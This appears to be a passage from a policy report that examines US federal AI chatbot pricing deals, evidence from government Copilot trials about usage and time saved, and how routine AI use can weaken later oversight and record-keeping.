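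Constantin described the 1.5 million users in June as daily users. A few days later, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gave the same number for people who use the site, without calling them daily users. The September figures make Constantin's description doubtful, because officials then counted only a third as many heavy users.

Several things could have helped GenAI.mil grow faster than USAi. A single decision opened it to the whole defence workforce, while each civilian agency had to request USAi. Pentagon leaders also pressed staff to use GenAI.mil, and by June officials were openly pleased that it was helping to write reports to Congress. In September the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the site, which already had Gemini models, so some of that month's visitors may have come to try the new ones.

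### What replaced the dollar

In August 2026, a month before three of the cheap offers were due to expire, GSA had published no renewal terms for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so agencies preparing their budgets for October had little information about prices. Carahsoft, the reseller that handles many of these orders, told Gemini customers that they would have to renew at a price per user. It said that ChatGPT subscriptions would not renew automatically and that the price would depend on the number of users.

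USAi changed first, when GSA introduced a platform fee and usage charges at the start of September. GSA gave no details when Will asked about them for *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026).

GSA then announced a new agreement with OpenAI, to start on 1 October. Agencies pay for the tokens they use, at a 50 per cent discount. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure how much a model reads and writes. GSA said there would be no platform fee or minimum order, and that state, local and tribal governments could join.

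Anthropic kept its $1 price for one more month, then switched on 27 October to a 40 per cent discount on tokens, again with no minimum. Google's 47-cent offer, already extended once, ran out on Sunday 15 November. Two days later, GSA's site showed that the offer would continue until the end of February, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of AI, gave these terms on 25 November 2026:

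| Tool | First price | Price in late November 2026 | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50 per cent off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40 per cent off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |
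| USAi | Free | Platform fee plus usage | No end date listed |

Paying by the token suits a workforce with uneven usage. Whitman said GSA's data showed a wide gap between heavy and light users, so a flat price for everyone would mean paying for many licences that people hardly use.

In an invented example, an agency has 1,000 staff. A hundred of them each use $100 worth of tokens a month at list price, and the other 900 each use $2 worth. At half price the agency pays $5,900 a month, or $70,800 a year, compared with the $191,000 it would have paid for subscriptions before OneGov. The heavy users account for 85 per cent of the bill.

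Now suppose those hundred people start handing whole tasks to the chatbot and use four times as much. The bill rises to about $250,000 a year, even though the other 900 people have changed nothing. Tracy Woo of the analyst firm Forrester made the same point about heavy users in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Gartner, another analyst firm, says vendors don't explain how they count tokens clearly enough for customers to predict their costs. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports. Whitman wants agencies to control automated use through one central point because such use "can get out of hand real quick".

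The discount is a percentage of the company's list price, so it protects an agency from price increases only if the contract also fixes that list price. The bill would also rise if a newer model wrote more tokens to answer the same question, even at the same price per token.

Under the one-dollar deals, agencies had no financial reason to ration use. Now they do, because each question costs money, but starting still costs almost nothing. An annual subscription requires someone to decide whether to renew, while the new terms have no minimum and no renewal date before the end of 2028. An agency can therefore keep paying monthly bills without asking whether the tool is worth having, unless a budget officer notices how much the bills have grown.

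### Tillipman's warning

Jessica Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University, had predicted trouble at this stage. In a March 2026 paper, she called the promotional price "a nominal cost that makes the transaction sound exciting and low risk". She argued that the real costs come later, from running the tool, depending on it and having less power to negotiate.

She argues that during a cheap year staff save projects and past conversations in one chatbot, learn what it does well and build it into their procedures, while the agency gets out of practice at doing the work another way. People then usually stay with what they have because moving is a nuisance, even though no technical barrier stops the agency from switching. She accepts that the deals may not tie the agency to one product in the traditional sense. She told a webinar that she "would weep" if she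 had to delete her own Claude account, with her projects in it.

By the time the promotion ends, the company knows that leaving would be disruptive and can charge more. An agency can ask for a price cap, or the right to take its data elsewhere, while it is still deciding whether to join, but afterwards it has much less to offer in return. Tillipman wrote that this early leverage "will not survive renewal". She wants companies to commit to the price after the promotion before agencies sign up, and agencies to keep the ability to leave.

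Federal purchasing rules use the term "buying-in" for part of this, which means bidding below expected costs in the hope of recovering the loss on later contracts. The rules direct contracting officers to guard against it.

Mike Horton, former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop he suspected the companies wanted him to build his department's workflows on their products, so that when the price went up "I'll still be locked into them" (*GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, 2026).

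In August 2025 a competitor, Ask Sage, which sells an AI platform to government, filed a protest with the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that hears disputes over federal contracts. It argued that $1 was a teaser price, since commercial chatbots cost $20 to $35 per user per month (Centre Law Group, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*, 2025). Ask Sage had an interest in the outcome, but its complaint raises a problem with GSA's assurance that agencies must still obtain quotes and document a fair choice when they place OneGov orders. The competition is mostly a formality, because a company charging $20 per user per month cannot win against one charging $1 a year for everybody.

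### GSA's case for buying together

GSA says OneGov does not create lock-in, because agencies can still choose among products. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, argued in August 2026 that under the old system agencies bought the same software separately, on different terms and at different prices, so "we ultimately end up losing leverage". Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare, asked whether anyone would rather have 50 agencies negotiate for similar services than have one do it.

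Stanton also argued that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a long purchase. GSA makes the same argument for USAi, which it credits with sparing agencies months of duplicated approvals. A year's trial at almost no cost is a good way to find out whether staff want a tool. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected the trials to improve the next negotiation too. He told FedScoop in December 2025 that companies would have to come back with figures for actual usage and the cost of providing it. Smeltzer has said that GSA looks at which offers have not "taken flight" when deciding what to offer next.

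However, this usage data helps the company as well as the agency, because the company can see how much the agency depends on its product.

Some officials doubted that a single purchaser could serve everybody. Horton wanted a contract that set out his department's needs and that his own staff could enforce. GSA answered that it negotiates price and terms and leaves day-to-day support to agencies and companies. A person involved in the companies' talks with GSA similarly said that when something breaks, agencies call the company, not GSA.

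Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, rejected the idea that the later costs are hidden. An agency that pays full price for a licence also has to pay to connect the software to its systems and maintain it, so a discount doesn't change those costs. She said what matters is whether an agency gets something it needs for less than it was willing to pay.

By that standard, GSA's largest claim for OneGov looks doubtful. GSA says the AI deals saved about $1.4 billion and gave roughly 3.5 million employees access, or $400 in savings per employee. That is more than twice the old price of ChatGPT Enterprise and close to the top of the commercial range that Ask Sage quoted. If GSA is comparing the deals with the licences' normal price, much of the claimed savings is money that agencies would never have spent, as Whitman's remark about not wanting to buy everyone a licence suggests.

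### Who was right about renewal?

The autumn renewals provide the first evidence on Tillipman's prediction, and it is mixed. Agencies entered them with little information and little time, and the price of ChatGPT and Claude rose from almost nothing to a real charge. But agencies are not locked into exploitative terms. They can stop using ChatGPT at any time and owe nothing more, and the ChatGPT discount lasts for 27 months.

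Competition probably helped. GSA had deals with five chatbot companies, and an agency that found tokens too expensive could still get Gemini for 47 cents. That limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge, at least until February. Google may also simply be giving its customers more time to become dependent.

Nobody outside these companies can say whether 50 per cent off is a good price without knowing what large private customers pay. Felipe Millon, who runs OpenAI's government sales, said the biggest departments would probably get better prices than a commercial customer because of their size. If so, a large department might have negotiated part of the discount by itself.

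No agency appears to have announced dropping a OneGov chatbot because of the new prices. This is weak evidence of lock-in, because the prices have applied for only about two months and an agency can cut its use without announcing it. The companies' own figures show growth. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that weekly users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February, and that use across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. Around 500 federal, state and local organizations now use Claude.

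Anthropic published those figures on the day it announced the new price, so all the growth happened while the tool was nearly free. It also gave no starting number, and Claude for Government became generally available only on 30 September, so the February total may have been small. The next figures will be more informative, particularly if they show how much agencies spend. A fall would suggest that many staff used the tools because they cost so little. If the figures rise, the tools could be useful or people could find it hard to go back, and spending figures alone could not show which.

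Agencies that withdrew a tool might not end its use. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 per cent of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organization had not approved. Withdrawing the official chatbot could raise that share, which gives managers a reason to renew even if the tool does not impress them. That reason applies equally to every chatbot on the list, so it does not tie managers to a particular company.

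### Building an assistant, or adding one to the office software

OneGov gave agencies separate chatbots from outside companies, but governments have also built their own. Open Government Products, a Singapore government engineering team, built an assistant called Pair for public officers. In January 2025 Britain announced Humphrey, a set of tools from its Incubator for AI that included a chat assistant and software for summarizing meetings. Both governments wrote the software that staff see and rented the language models behind it from private companies.

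USAi is a version of the same idea. The government pays for the work once, controls the site that staff log into, and can replace the model behind it without anyone having to learn a new program. Whitman said many agencies can reach only the models that their one or two cloud providers offer, whereas USAi lets them compare the leading companies' models and see GSA's tests of each. GSA also gets its own usage records instead of relying on a seller's. All of this should strengthen the government's position in the next negotiation, since changing models is easier when staff are used to the platform rather than to one company's product.

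The drawback is that somebody has to maintain the platform. Whitman did not want to run it without a programme office large enough to avoid a "sub-quality product", and that office is one reason agencies now pay a platform fee. The fee is hard to justify because the ChatGPT deal in GSA's other programme doesn't have one. An agency that needs only ChatGPT therefore has little reason to use USAi. An agency that wants the option to switch between models might use it, if it values that option enough to pay for it every year, even if it never switches.

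Microsoft sells its assistant, Copilot, mainly as an addition to Word, Outlook and Teams, which agencies already use. Its OneGov deal made Copilot free for the first year. The deal also took 25 per cent off Microsoft 365 G5, the more expensive version of the office package, and 70 per cent off upgrades to it from the cheaper G3. Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts* described the offer as a bet that agencies would keep the discounted licences at full price.

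Staff can start using the assistant easily because they already have accounts, the agency already has a contract, and the assistant appears inside programs they open every day. GSA reminds agencies in its buying guide that they may already have AI through existing tools. Google takes a similar approach. The Department of Transportation chose Google's office package under a five-year, $89 million contract, and Google and Carahsoft executives credited the OneGov discount with making it possible. About 50,000 staff are due to move, so the contract works out to roughly $350 per person per year.

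| | Separate chatbot | Government platform | Add-on to office software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ChatGPT through OneGov | USAi | Microsoft Copilot |
| Who pays to get started | Mostly the company, through its discount | The central agency | Mostly the company, in the first year |
| What an agency loses by leaving | Saved projects and staff habits | The shared site, though its models are on sale elsewhere | Little if it drops only the assistant, a great deal if it changes its office software |
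| Main source of bargaining power | Rival chatbots on the same price list | The ability to replace the model | A credible threat to change office software |

An agency can in principle stop paying for Copilot and keep its email. But one that used the discount to move up to G5 has committed to a more expensive product for everyone, and may find it hard to tell how much of the later bill is for AI. Few agencies could credibly threaten to replace their email and document software over the price of a chatbot. A Microsoft spokesperson told FedScoop that the company was committed to OneGov but gave no details of what agencies will pay when the offer expires.

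## Does supplying a tool cause routine use?

Chatbots became popular with the public in late 2022, before governments supplied them to staff. Staff began using them at work, and officials bought licences partly for that reason. If existing demand fully explains routine use, central supply has added little to it, because most of the people governments now count as users would have used some chatbot anyway, and many others with a licence ignore it.

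The order of events gives this argument some support. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) reports that when Britain's Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to put sensitive data into chatbots, staff across Whitehall were already using them to draft policy and letters. In New Zealand, a public service union surveyed 900 members, and 94 per cent described their use of AI as self-initiated, according to the NZ Herald. That answer is ambiguous, because someone who uses a chatbot their department supplied, without being told to, could also call that use self-initiated.

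AI use among American public-sector employees has grown steadily. In Gallup surveys reported by Makridis in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, the share who used it at work at least a few times a year rose from 17 per cent in spring 2023 to 28 per cent a year later and 43 per cent at the end of 2025. The share grew by 11 points in the first year and about 10 a year afterwards, with no visible jump after GSA's near-free deals began in August 2025. Private-sector employees reached 41 per cent without any help from GSA.

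Neither comparison settles whether supplying a tool causes routine use. Federal staff are a minority of public employees, and the cheap deals had covered them for only a few months. Private companies also buy chatbots for their staff, so the private-sector figure doesn't show what people do when nobody supplies a tool.

### How often staff used Copilot

The most detailed evidence on how people use a tool after receiving it comes from trials of Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. The British government gave it to 20,000 staff in 12 organizations for the last three months of 2024 (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). Two of the 12 also evaluated their own licences. The Department for Business and Trade studied 1,000 in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), and the Department for Work and Pensions studied 3,549 (DWP 2026).

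Australia had run a similar trial in the first half of 2024, with about 5,765 licences, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* gives the government's results. The Treasury started later and reported separately in its *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025).

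| Evaluation | Staff with licences | Share using Copilot | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | About 80% at least once in 30 days | Microsoft's usage records |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | 64% in an average week, 30% on an average working day | Microsoft's usage records |
| DWP | 3,549 | 65% daily | Survey of users |
| Digital Transformation Agency | About 5,765 | One in three daily | Survey of users |
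| Australian Treasury | 218 | 22% at least four or five times a week | Survey of users |

The usage rate depends heavily on the definition of a user. A person who asked Copilot for one meeting summary a month counts towards the 80 per cent in the first row. At the Department for Business and Trade, daily use peaked at 50 per cent on 8 October, soon after the pilot began. Over the whole pilot, the average licence holder took 72 actions in 63 working days, or little more than one a day. If routine use means using the tool on most working days, only about a third of these staff were routine users.

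At the Australian Treasury, Copilot use was low and fell short of the organizers' expectations, even though all 218 participants had applied to take part, the installation went smoothly, and 42 participants served as champions who helped their colleagues. Participants struggled to find instructions that worked, and Copilot sometimes invented content. It also could not work across several Microsoft programs at once, which the evaluators thought was probably due to the Treasury's own security settings. Some participants found that correcting Copilot took longer than doing the task by hand.

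These figures are for 2024 tools, and today's models are much more capable, so current use is probably higher. The best recent evidence is the heavy use of the Pentagon's chatbot site, though the defence secretary had told staff there to log in.

The Department for Business and Trade came closest to testing the effect of supply alone. It gave about 700 licences to volunteers and about 300 to staff picked at random. Heavy use by the random group would have been good evidence that supplying a tool creates use among people who hadn't asked for it. The department could not measure that group's use because Microsoft's dashboard did not give figures for individual licence holders.

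It did ask everyone to keep a diary for a week. The randomly chosen staff had about 30 per cent of the licences but sent in only 18 per cent of the diaries, so volunteers were roughly twice as likely to respond. The randomly chosen staff who responded were as satisfied as the volunteers, but anyone who had ignored the licence had little reason to fill in a diary about it.

### Why reported savings exceed measured ones

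The British government's headline result was that users saved 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The Government Digital Service calculated this from a survey in which users chose a range for their time saved, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. It used the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes.

Only 7,115 of the 20,000 staff answered, and they were not typical. Of those who answered, 2 per cent said they had never used Copilot, while usage records show that nearly a fifth of licence holders were inactive in any given month. If the staff who did not answer saved no time, the average saving would fall to about nine minutes. The true figure is probably between nine and 26 minutes, before allowing for errors in people's estimates.

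A more recent Japanese survey found similar time savings. The news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) that the government's chatbot, Gennai, saved staff an estimated 1.83 hours a week, or about 22 minutes a working day. The survey covered 6,439 staff in August and September 2026. Both this estimate and the British one rely on staff reports of their own savings, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

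To report how much time a tool saved, people have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. The Department for Business and Trade asked for this guess in its diaries, then made two corrections. It counted the time spent as a loss when people did not use Copilot's output, and when they did a task only because they had Copilot.

The corrections removed much of the benefit. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and image generation went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

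The department also watched 11 people work, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Quality with (out of 5) | Quality without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
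| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

In the diaries, people thought Copilot saved them time on data analysis, among other tasks. When observed doing data analysis, Copilot users took longer and did worse. The department nevertheless concluded that the two methods showed similar trends and that bias had little effect, which is fair for summaries and emails but not for data analysis. Each group had only two or three people, so one skilled Excel user could have produced the difference. The observations therefore cannot establish the size of any effect, but they do show that people can think Copilot saves them time when it slows them down.

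DWP tried to improve on self-reported savings by comparing 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. It asked both groups how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, rather than how much time Copilot saved. It put the saving at 19 minutes a day, which appears to be the average of eight separate estimates, from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for finding information. Added together, the estimates come to 155 minutes per person a day, and it is hard to believe that a saving that large would go unnoticed by others.

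The estimate also depends heavily on whether it is adjusted for staff's interest in AI. It was 19 minutes with the adjustment and 10 to 12 without it. DWP suggests this is because enthusiasts may spend longer on tasks in the first place. But it measured interest in February and March 2025, months after users had received Copilot, so the tool itself may have made them more interested. Adjusting for something the tool has changed can distort the estimate in either direction.

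Saving time may also not lead to more work getting done. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, compares this to electric motors, which were on sale in the 1880s but did little for American factories until the 1920s, when managers rearranged the factory floor around them.

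Self-reports do show whether staff want to keep a tool. In the Australian trial, 86 per cent of participants wanted to keep Copilot, though two-thirds used it a few times a week or less. At DWP, half of users said they had been extremely interested in getting a licence, and 77 per cent were extremely interested in having it extended. This resembles the endowment effect in the default experiments. The licence also cost these users nothing, so they had no reason to give it up. Supplying a tool may therefore make staff want to keep it sooner than it makes them use it routinely.

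### Training and managers

Staff at the internal control office of the Federal District's health department in Brasília could have opened a free chatbot in a browser at any time, but they weren't using one to speed up their work. In *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Gomes (2026) argues that they lacked training. Most had a background in health, but their job was to write legal documents about disciplinary cases.

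Gomes designed a 20-hour course for the Federal District's school of government. It covered how the models work, how to write instructions for them, where they fit into an official's tasks, and what data protection law forbids. The health unit's staff took it and continued to use free versions of commercial tools. The unit's average processing time fell by 18.2 per cent in 2024, from just under 18 days to about 14.7. A second unit, in the economic development department, halved its processing time in 2025 after adopting the same method.

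Staff started using AI here without a central licence, so supplying the tool was not necessary. The case is weaker evidence that training was the cause. Gomes designed and taught the course, managed both units and signed the report that supplies the health unit's figures, as the paper discloses. Neither unit had a comparison group. The health unit also had a bad year in 2023, when a batch of overdue cases forced staff to work on their days off. It gained a new advisory office that October. Given both changes, processing might have become faster in 2024 without any AI.

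Other evidence suggests that training matters, but that a lack of skills is not the only barrier. In the Australian government trial, 75 per cent of participants who had at least three forms of training were confident using Copilot, compared with 47 per cent of those who had one. At the Department for Business and Trade, staff who had spent two hours or more teaching themselves were more satisfied, while attending the department's own sessions made little difference. Either result could arise because people who like the tool spend more time learning it. According to Digital.govt.nz, New Zealand's government agencies named staff skills, cost and security as their main barriers.

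InnovateUS, an American programme, has trained 250,000 public servants. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* reports encouraging results on confidence but says it is still an open question whether the learning changes everyday work.

Managers seem to matter too. Makridis found that in American public organizations that had adopted AI, 65 per cent of employees with supportive managers used it frequently, compared with 37 per cent of those without. Total use differed much less, at 88 and 78 per cent, so a manager's support was linked mainly to how often employees used AI. Here too the cause could run the other way, since managers may encourage AI most in teams where it already works well.

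### Staff who use unapproved tools

The best evidence for the demand argument comes from surveys of shadow AI. The Thomson Reuters study found that 27 per cent of government professionals used unapproved tools, compared with 34 per cent of professionals across all industries (Butler, 2026, *Shadow AI in government*). Thomson Reuters sells software to governments, so it has an interest in the problem. In Britain, the think tank Re:State surveyed 1,265 civil servants in 2025. Hill reports that 30 per cent used AI at work, and 59 per cent of those at least sometimes used tools their department had not given them. That is about 18 per cent of the whole sample.

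Such estimates depend on whom a survey asks and how. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a survey by the security company UpGuard in which more than 80 per cent of workers across the economy used unapproved tools. People may also underreport use that breaks the rules, or not know which tools their employer has approved.

Even the lower figures mean that many staff will use AI without an official tool. Butler blames slow procurement for much of this unofficial use, because staff can open a consumer chatbot at once while the official one takes months. If staff will put government records into some chatbot anyway, a department is better off when it has checked that chatbot and can monitor it. That gives governments a reason to supply one even if doing so doesn't increase use.

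Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* provides evidence for both sides. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Where approved tools and support were scarce, 64 per cent of enthusiastic AI users logged in through personal accounts and 70 per cent used AI for work without their manager knowing. Supplying approved tools to these users would mostly move their existing use into official channels.

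But in the same poorly equipped workplaces, a third of those who used AI privately never used it at work, and some of them would probably start if they had an approved tool. A small agency told GSA that it could not have had such capabilities without the government's shared platform. In workplaces where AI was well built into systems but enthusiasm was low, 39 per cent of staff had never used an AI tool.

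Supplying a tool can change which tool people use, whether they use one at all, or neither. A department that counts only log-ins to its own chatbot cannot tell whether a user is new to chatbots or has switched from a personal account.

### Computing power that users must apply for

Public computing programmes do not give everyone an account. Researchers applying to the US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, must describe their project and say how much computing time it needs, and reviewers then decide. The first awards, in May 2024, went to 35 projects, fewer than had applied. Britain's AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer, also allocates time by application. India subsidises approved users, paying up to 40 per cent of their bills at private data centres, which together offered about 38,000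 processors by late 2025.

These programmes keep an approval step because a processor that is training one team's model cannot train another's. If researchers ask for three million hours and the machine has one million, somebody has to refuse two-thirds of the time requested. A chatbot question takes so little computing time that the supplier can give everyone access on the first day without asking what they intend to do with it.

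An application also shows demand before the government supplies anything. The evidence is imperfect, since researchers may ask for more than they need if they expect cuts, and those who expect a refusal may not apply. But each project starts with someone explaining why it needs the resource, which the user of an unlimited chatbot licence never has to do.

The approval step has limits. Reviewers approve a project, but not every later use of the model it produces. A programme can also loosen its conditions as capacity grows, because refusing an applicant is harder to justify when processors are idle.

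### How to separate supply from demand

A fair test would compare total AI use, including use of personal accounts, between people who have the tool and similar people who don't. In an invented example, a department gives licences to 100 staff, and 60 of them use AI every week. Among 100 similar colleagues without licences, 35 use AI every week on their own accounts. Supplying the tool has therefore caused 25 of the 60 to become regular users, although the department's dashboard shows all 60. If unapproved use among the licence holders also drops from 35 people to ten, that is a second effect of supply, which the dashboard doesn't show.

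Allocating licences at random is the simplest way to get similar groups of people with and without them. The Department for Business and Trade allocated 300 licences at random, but it lacked usage figures for individuals and did not survey a matching group of non-users. Researchers at Microsoft and Harvard ran a randomized experiment in private companies, giving about half of some 6,000 office workers access to Copilot. Those who used it spent less time on email, but their time in meetings hardly changed. The study used records from Microsoft's own software, which cannot show whether workers without access were using a chatbot elsewhere.

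A department that cannot allocate licences at random could use its waiting list as a comparison group. DWP gave out licences first come, first served. Staff who applied just too late were probably about as keen as those who applied just in time, so comparing them would have removed much of the difference in enthusiasm. DWP instead drew its comparison group from the wider workforce, matching on grade and business area.

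Another method is a staggered rollout, in which agencies get the tool on different dates and researchers compare those that have it with those still waiting. This works only if the keenest agencies don't go first. Australia staggered its trial by accident, and the Digital Transformation Agency listed the uneven start as a limitation. But the Treasury started in May 2024, months after the main trial began in January, because its staff were preparing the national budget, not because they were less keen on AI.

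Evaluators could have used the delay to test whether supplying the tool caused routine use, by surveying AI use in January, April and August in both the Treasury and agencies that had already started. They would still have had to account for the extra work that a budget brings. None of the government evaluations used this method, although the Australian Treasury's evaluators recommended experimental testing once the technology matures.

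Price changes offer another test. U.S. federal agencies now pay by use for ChatGPT and Claude but not yet for Gemini. If use of the first two falls and use of Gemini doesn't, price mattered. If agencies switch to Gemini, total use will stay about the same, so GSA would need figures for all three together. A small change would be hard to interpret because agencies pay the bill, and their staff may not know the price has changed until someone limits their use.

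## How do established defaults affect later oversight?

Governments that supply a tool without testing it first learn its effects while staff are coming to rely on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, other systems and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

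Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve his dilemma, so he advised decision-makers to prefer options they could easily correct and to keep looking for mistakes after they had chosen. British face search suggests that the ignorance in his dilemma is sometimes a choice. The Home Office could have tested its algorithm for bias years earlier with a few hundred volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory eventually did.

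In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops asked why people call some expansions of a system function creep and others innovation. In his account, function creep changes the kind of thing a system does, so gradually that people don't recognise that the change needs debate. A police force that doubles its face searches for robbery suspects is not an example, because it is still using the system for the same purpose. Georgia's school police, who used a licence-plate network to check where pupils lived, fit his definition well. The spread of British face search to minor crimes is a less clear case, because a minister publicly asked for it.

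A use that has become routine can weaken later oversight in four ways. Legislators may write the law to fit a system that officials have already bought. Officials may judge a new safeguard against the results they get now. There may come to be more uses than reviewers can examine. Rules that separate risky uses from ordinary ones may leave routine uses unexamined.

### Laws that arrive after the purchase

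Baden-Württemberg's parliament authorized police data analysis eight months after the police had signed for the software. The governing majority supported the purchase, so the case cannot show whether the contract changed the law.

A 2023 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is a closer comparison. The court found that Hesse's and Hamburg's laws on automated police data analysis, which had very similar wording, were both unconstitutional. It struck down Hamburg's law immediately but let Hesse's stay in force, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023. Hesse's police were already using Palantir's software, while Hamburg's had no such system running. Hesse's legislators then rewrote the rules around the system their police already had.

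### The current result as the yardstick

When British police chiefs reversed a fairer face-search setting after a month, they measured the loss against the number of leads that officers were used to getting. Suppose a benefits office decides 100 cases a week by hand and gets five wrong. With an AI tool, it decides 160 and gets 16 wrong. If a second official checks the tool's suggestions, the office decides 130 and gets four wrong. Checking reduces output by 30 cases compared with using the tool unchecked, but the office still decides 30 more than it did by hand.

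With the second check, the tool lets the office make 30 more decisions a week with one fewer error than working by hand, but 30 fewer decisions a week than the tool alone. A manager who considers the check before launch will probably see it as an improvement on working by hand, while one who considers it two years later will see the backlog it would create.

The US Office of Management and Budget's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) requires agencies assessing a risky AI use to set out its expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" and to repeat the assessment periodically. By the time of a repeat assessment, the tool may be the existing process, so the agency could end up comparing it with itself. An agency could avoid this by recording its performance before it adopts the tool and keeping those figures.

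### More uses than anyone can check

British forces were running about 5,600 face searches a week by early 2026. Suppose an independent office wanted to check every search by reading the officer's reason, the case file and the outcome. If each check takes 15 minutes and a reviewer spends 30 hours a week on checks, one reviewer can do 120 a week. The office would need 47 reviewers, or 94 if the number of searches doubled.

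Suppose instead that the office has two reviewers, who check 240 searches a week at random, and that one officer makes ten improper searches in a year. If forces run 1,400 searches a week in total, the chance that the reviewers pick at least one of those ten is about 85 per cent. If forces run 5,600 a week and the reviewers still check 240, the chance falls to about 35 per cent.

Sampling works better for faults that many searches share. If a tenth of all searches have no recorded reason, 240 random checks will find about 24 of them at either volume. As long as the records exist, growth in searches therefore hides one officer's misuse more than it hides a widespread failure. Flock's thinner audit logs make both harder to detect.

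AI tools can also become too numerous for reviewers to examine individually. Most federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget explained that as AI became "more ubiquitous", a separate entry for every use of off-the-shelf products was "impracticable". It listed 20 common uses that an agency may report once for all its offices, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and writing code. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to file an inventory, so the inventories omit the Pentagon's chatbot site, which has two million weekly users.

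Grouping routine uses such as email sorting makes sense, because few people would read 10,000 separate entries about them. But agencies must still report each high-impact use separately, so whether a use gets its own entry now depends on how the agency decides which uses are high-impact.

### When a chatbot prompt becomes a federal record

Another rule governs which records of AI use agencies must keep. The US government's acting chief records officer sent agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* on 21 August 2026 (Fischer, 2026).

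By law, information is a federal record if an agency made or received it in connection with public business and preserved it, or has reason to, as evidence of what the government did or for the value of the information itself. The Archives concluded that using a chatbot does not by itself create a record, because an exchange that nobody uses fails the preservation condition. Whether the exchange is a record depends on what staff do with the text afterwards, such as relying on it for a decision or circulating it to colleagues.

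| Material | Probably a record | Probably not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Staff save it in an agency system and circulate it or use it officially | An employee keeps it only for personal convenience |
| Answer | Staff save it in an agency system and use it in official business | Nobody acts on it |
| Meeting summary | Staff circulate it, or it is the official account | One person keeps it as a reminder |
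| Log of staff activity | The agency captures it for an investigation | It stays in the AI system |
| Software | The agency writes it or heavily modifies it | The agency uses a commercial product as sold |

Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* reported that uses of ChatGPT and Gemini are probably not records. The Archives exempted only the commercial software. An answer from ChatGPT is probably a record if an official saves it and relies on it in a decision.

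The guidance treats chatbot exchanges much like rough notes on paper, which were not records if the official never showed them to anyone. Keeping every exchange would also create an enormous store of sensitive text, most of it useless.

Agencies can throw away material that a later reviewer may need. Suppose an official asks a chatbot which of 30 grant applications look weakest, then writes her own assessments. If the answer influenced her, she arguably relied on it, but she may be the only person who knows. Even if the answer is a record, it may count as an "intermediary" one, used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it as soon as the later record exists. If it does, an inspector a year later would find her assessments but not the chatbot's answer.

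The rule on logs has a similar weakness. A log of staff activity becomes a record when the agency captures it and uses it for something like an investigation, but investigators often need the log to discover that there is something to investigate. Journalists found the immigration searches on Flock's network from such logs.

The Archives does not tell agencies to delete any of this. It says an agency may make a stricter choice, such as requiring staff who answer freedom of information requests to keep every prompt they use to search for documents. Each agency makes such decisions for itself, and the guidance covers only records law, not AI governance.

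### What counts as high-impact AI

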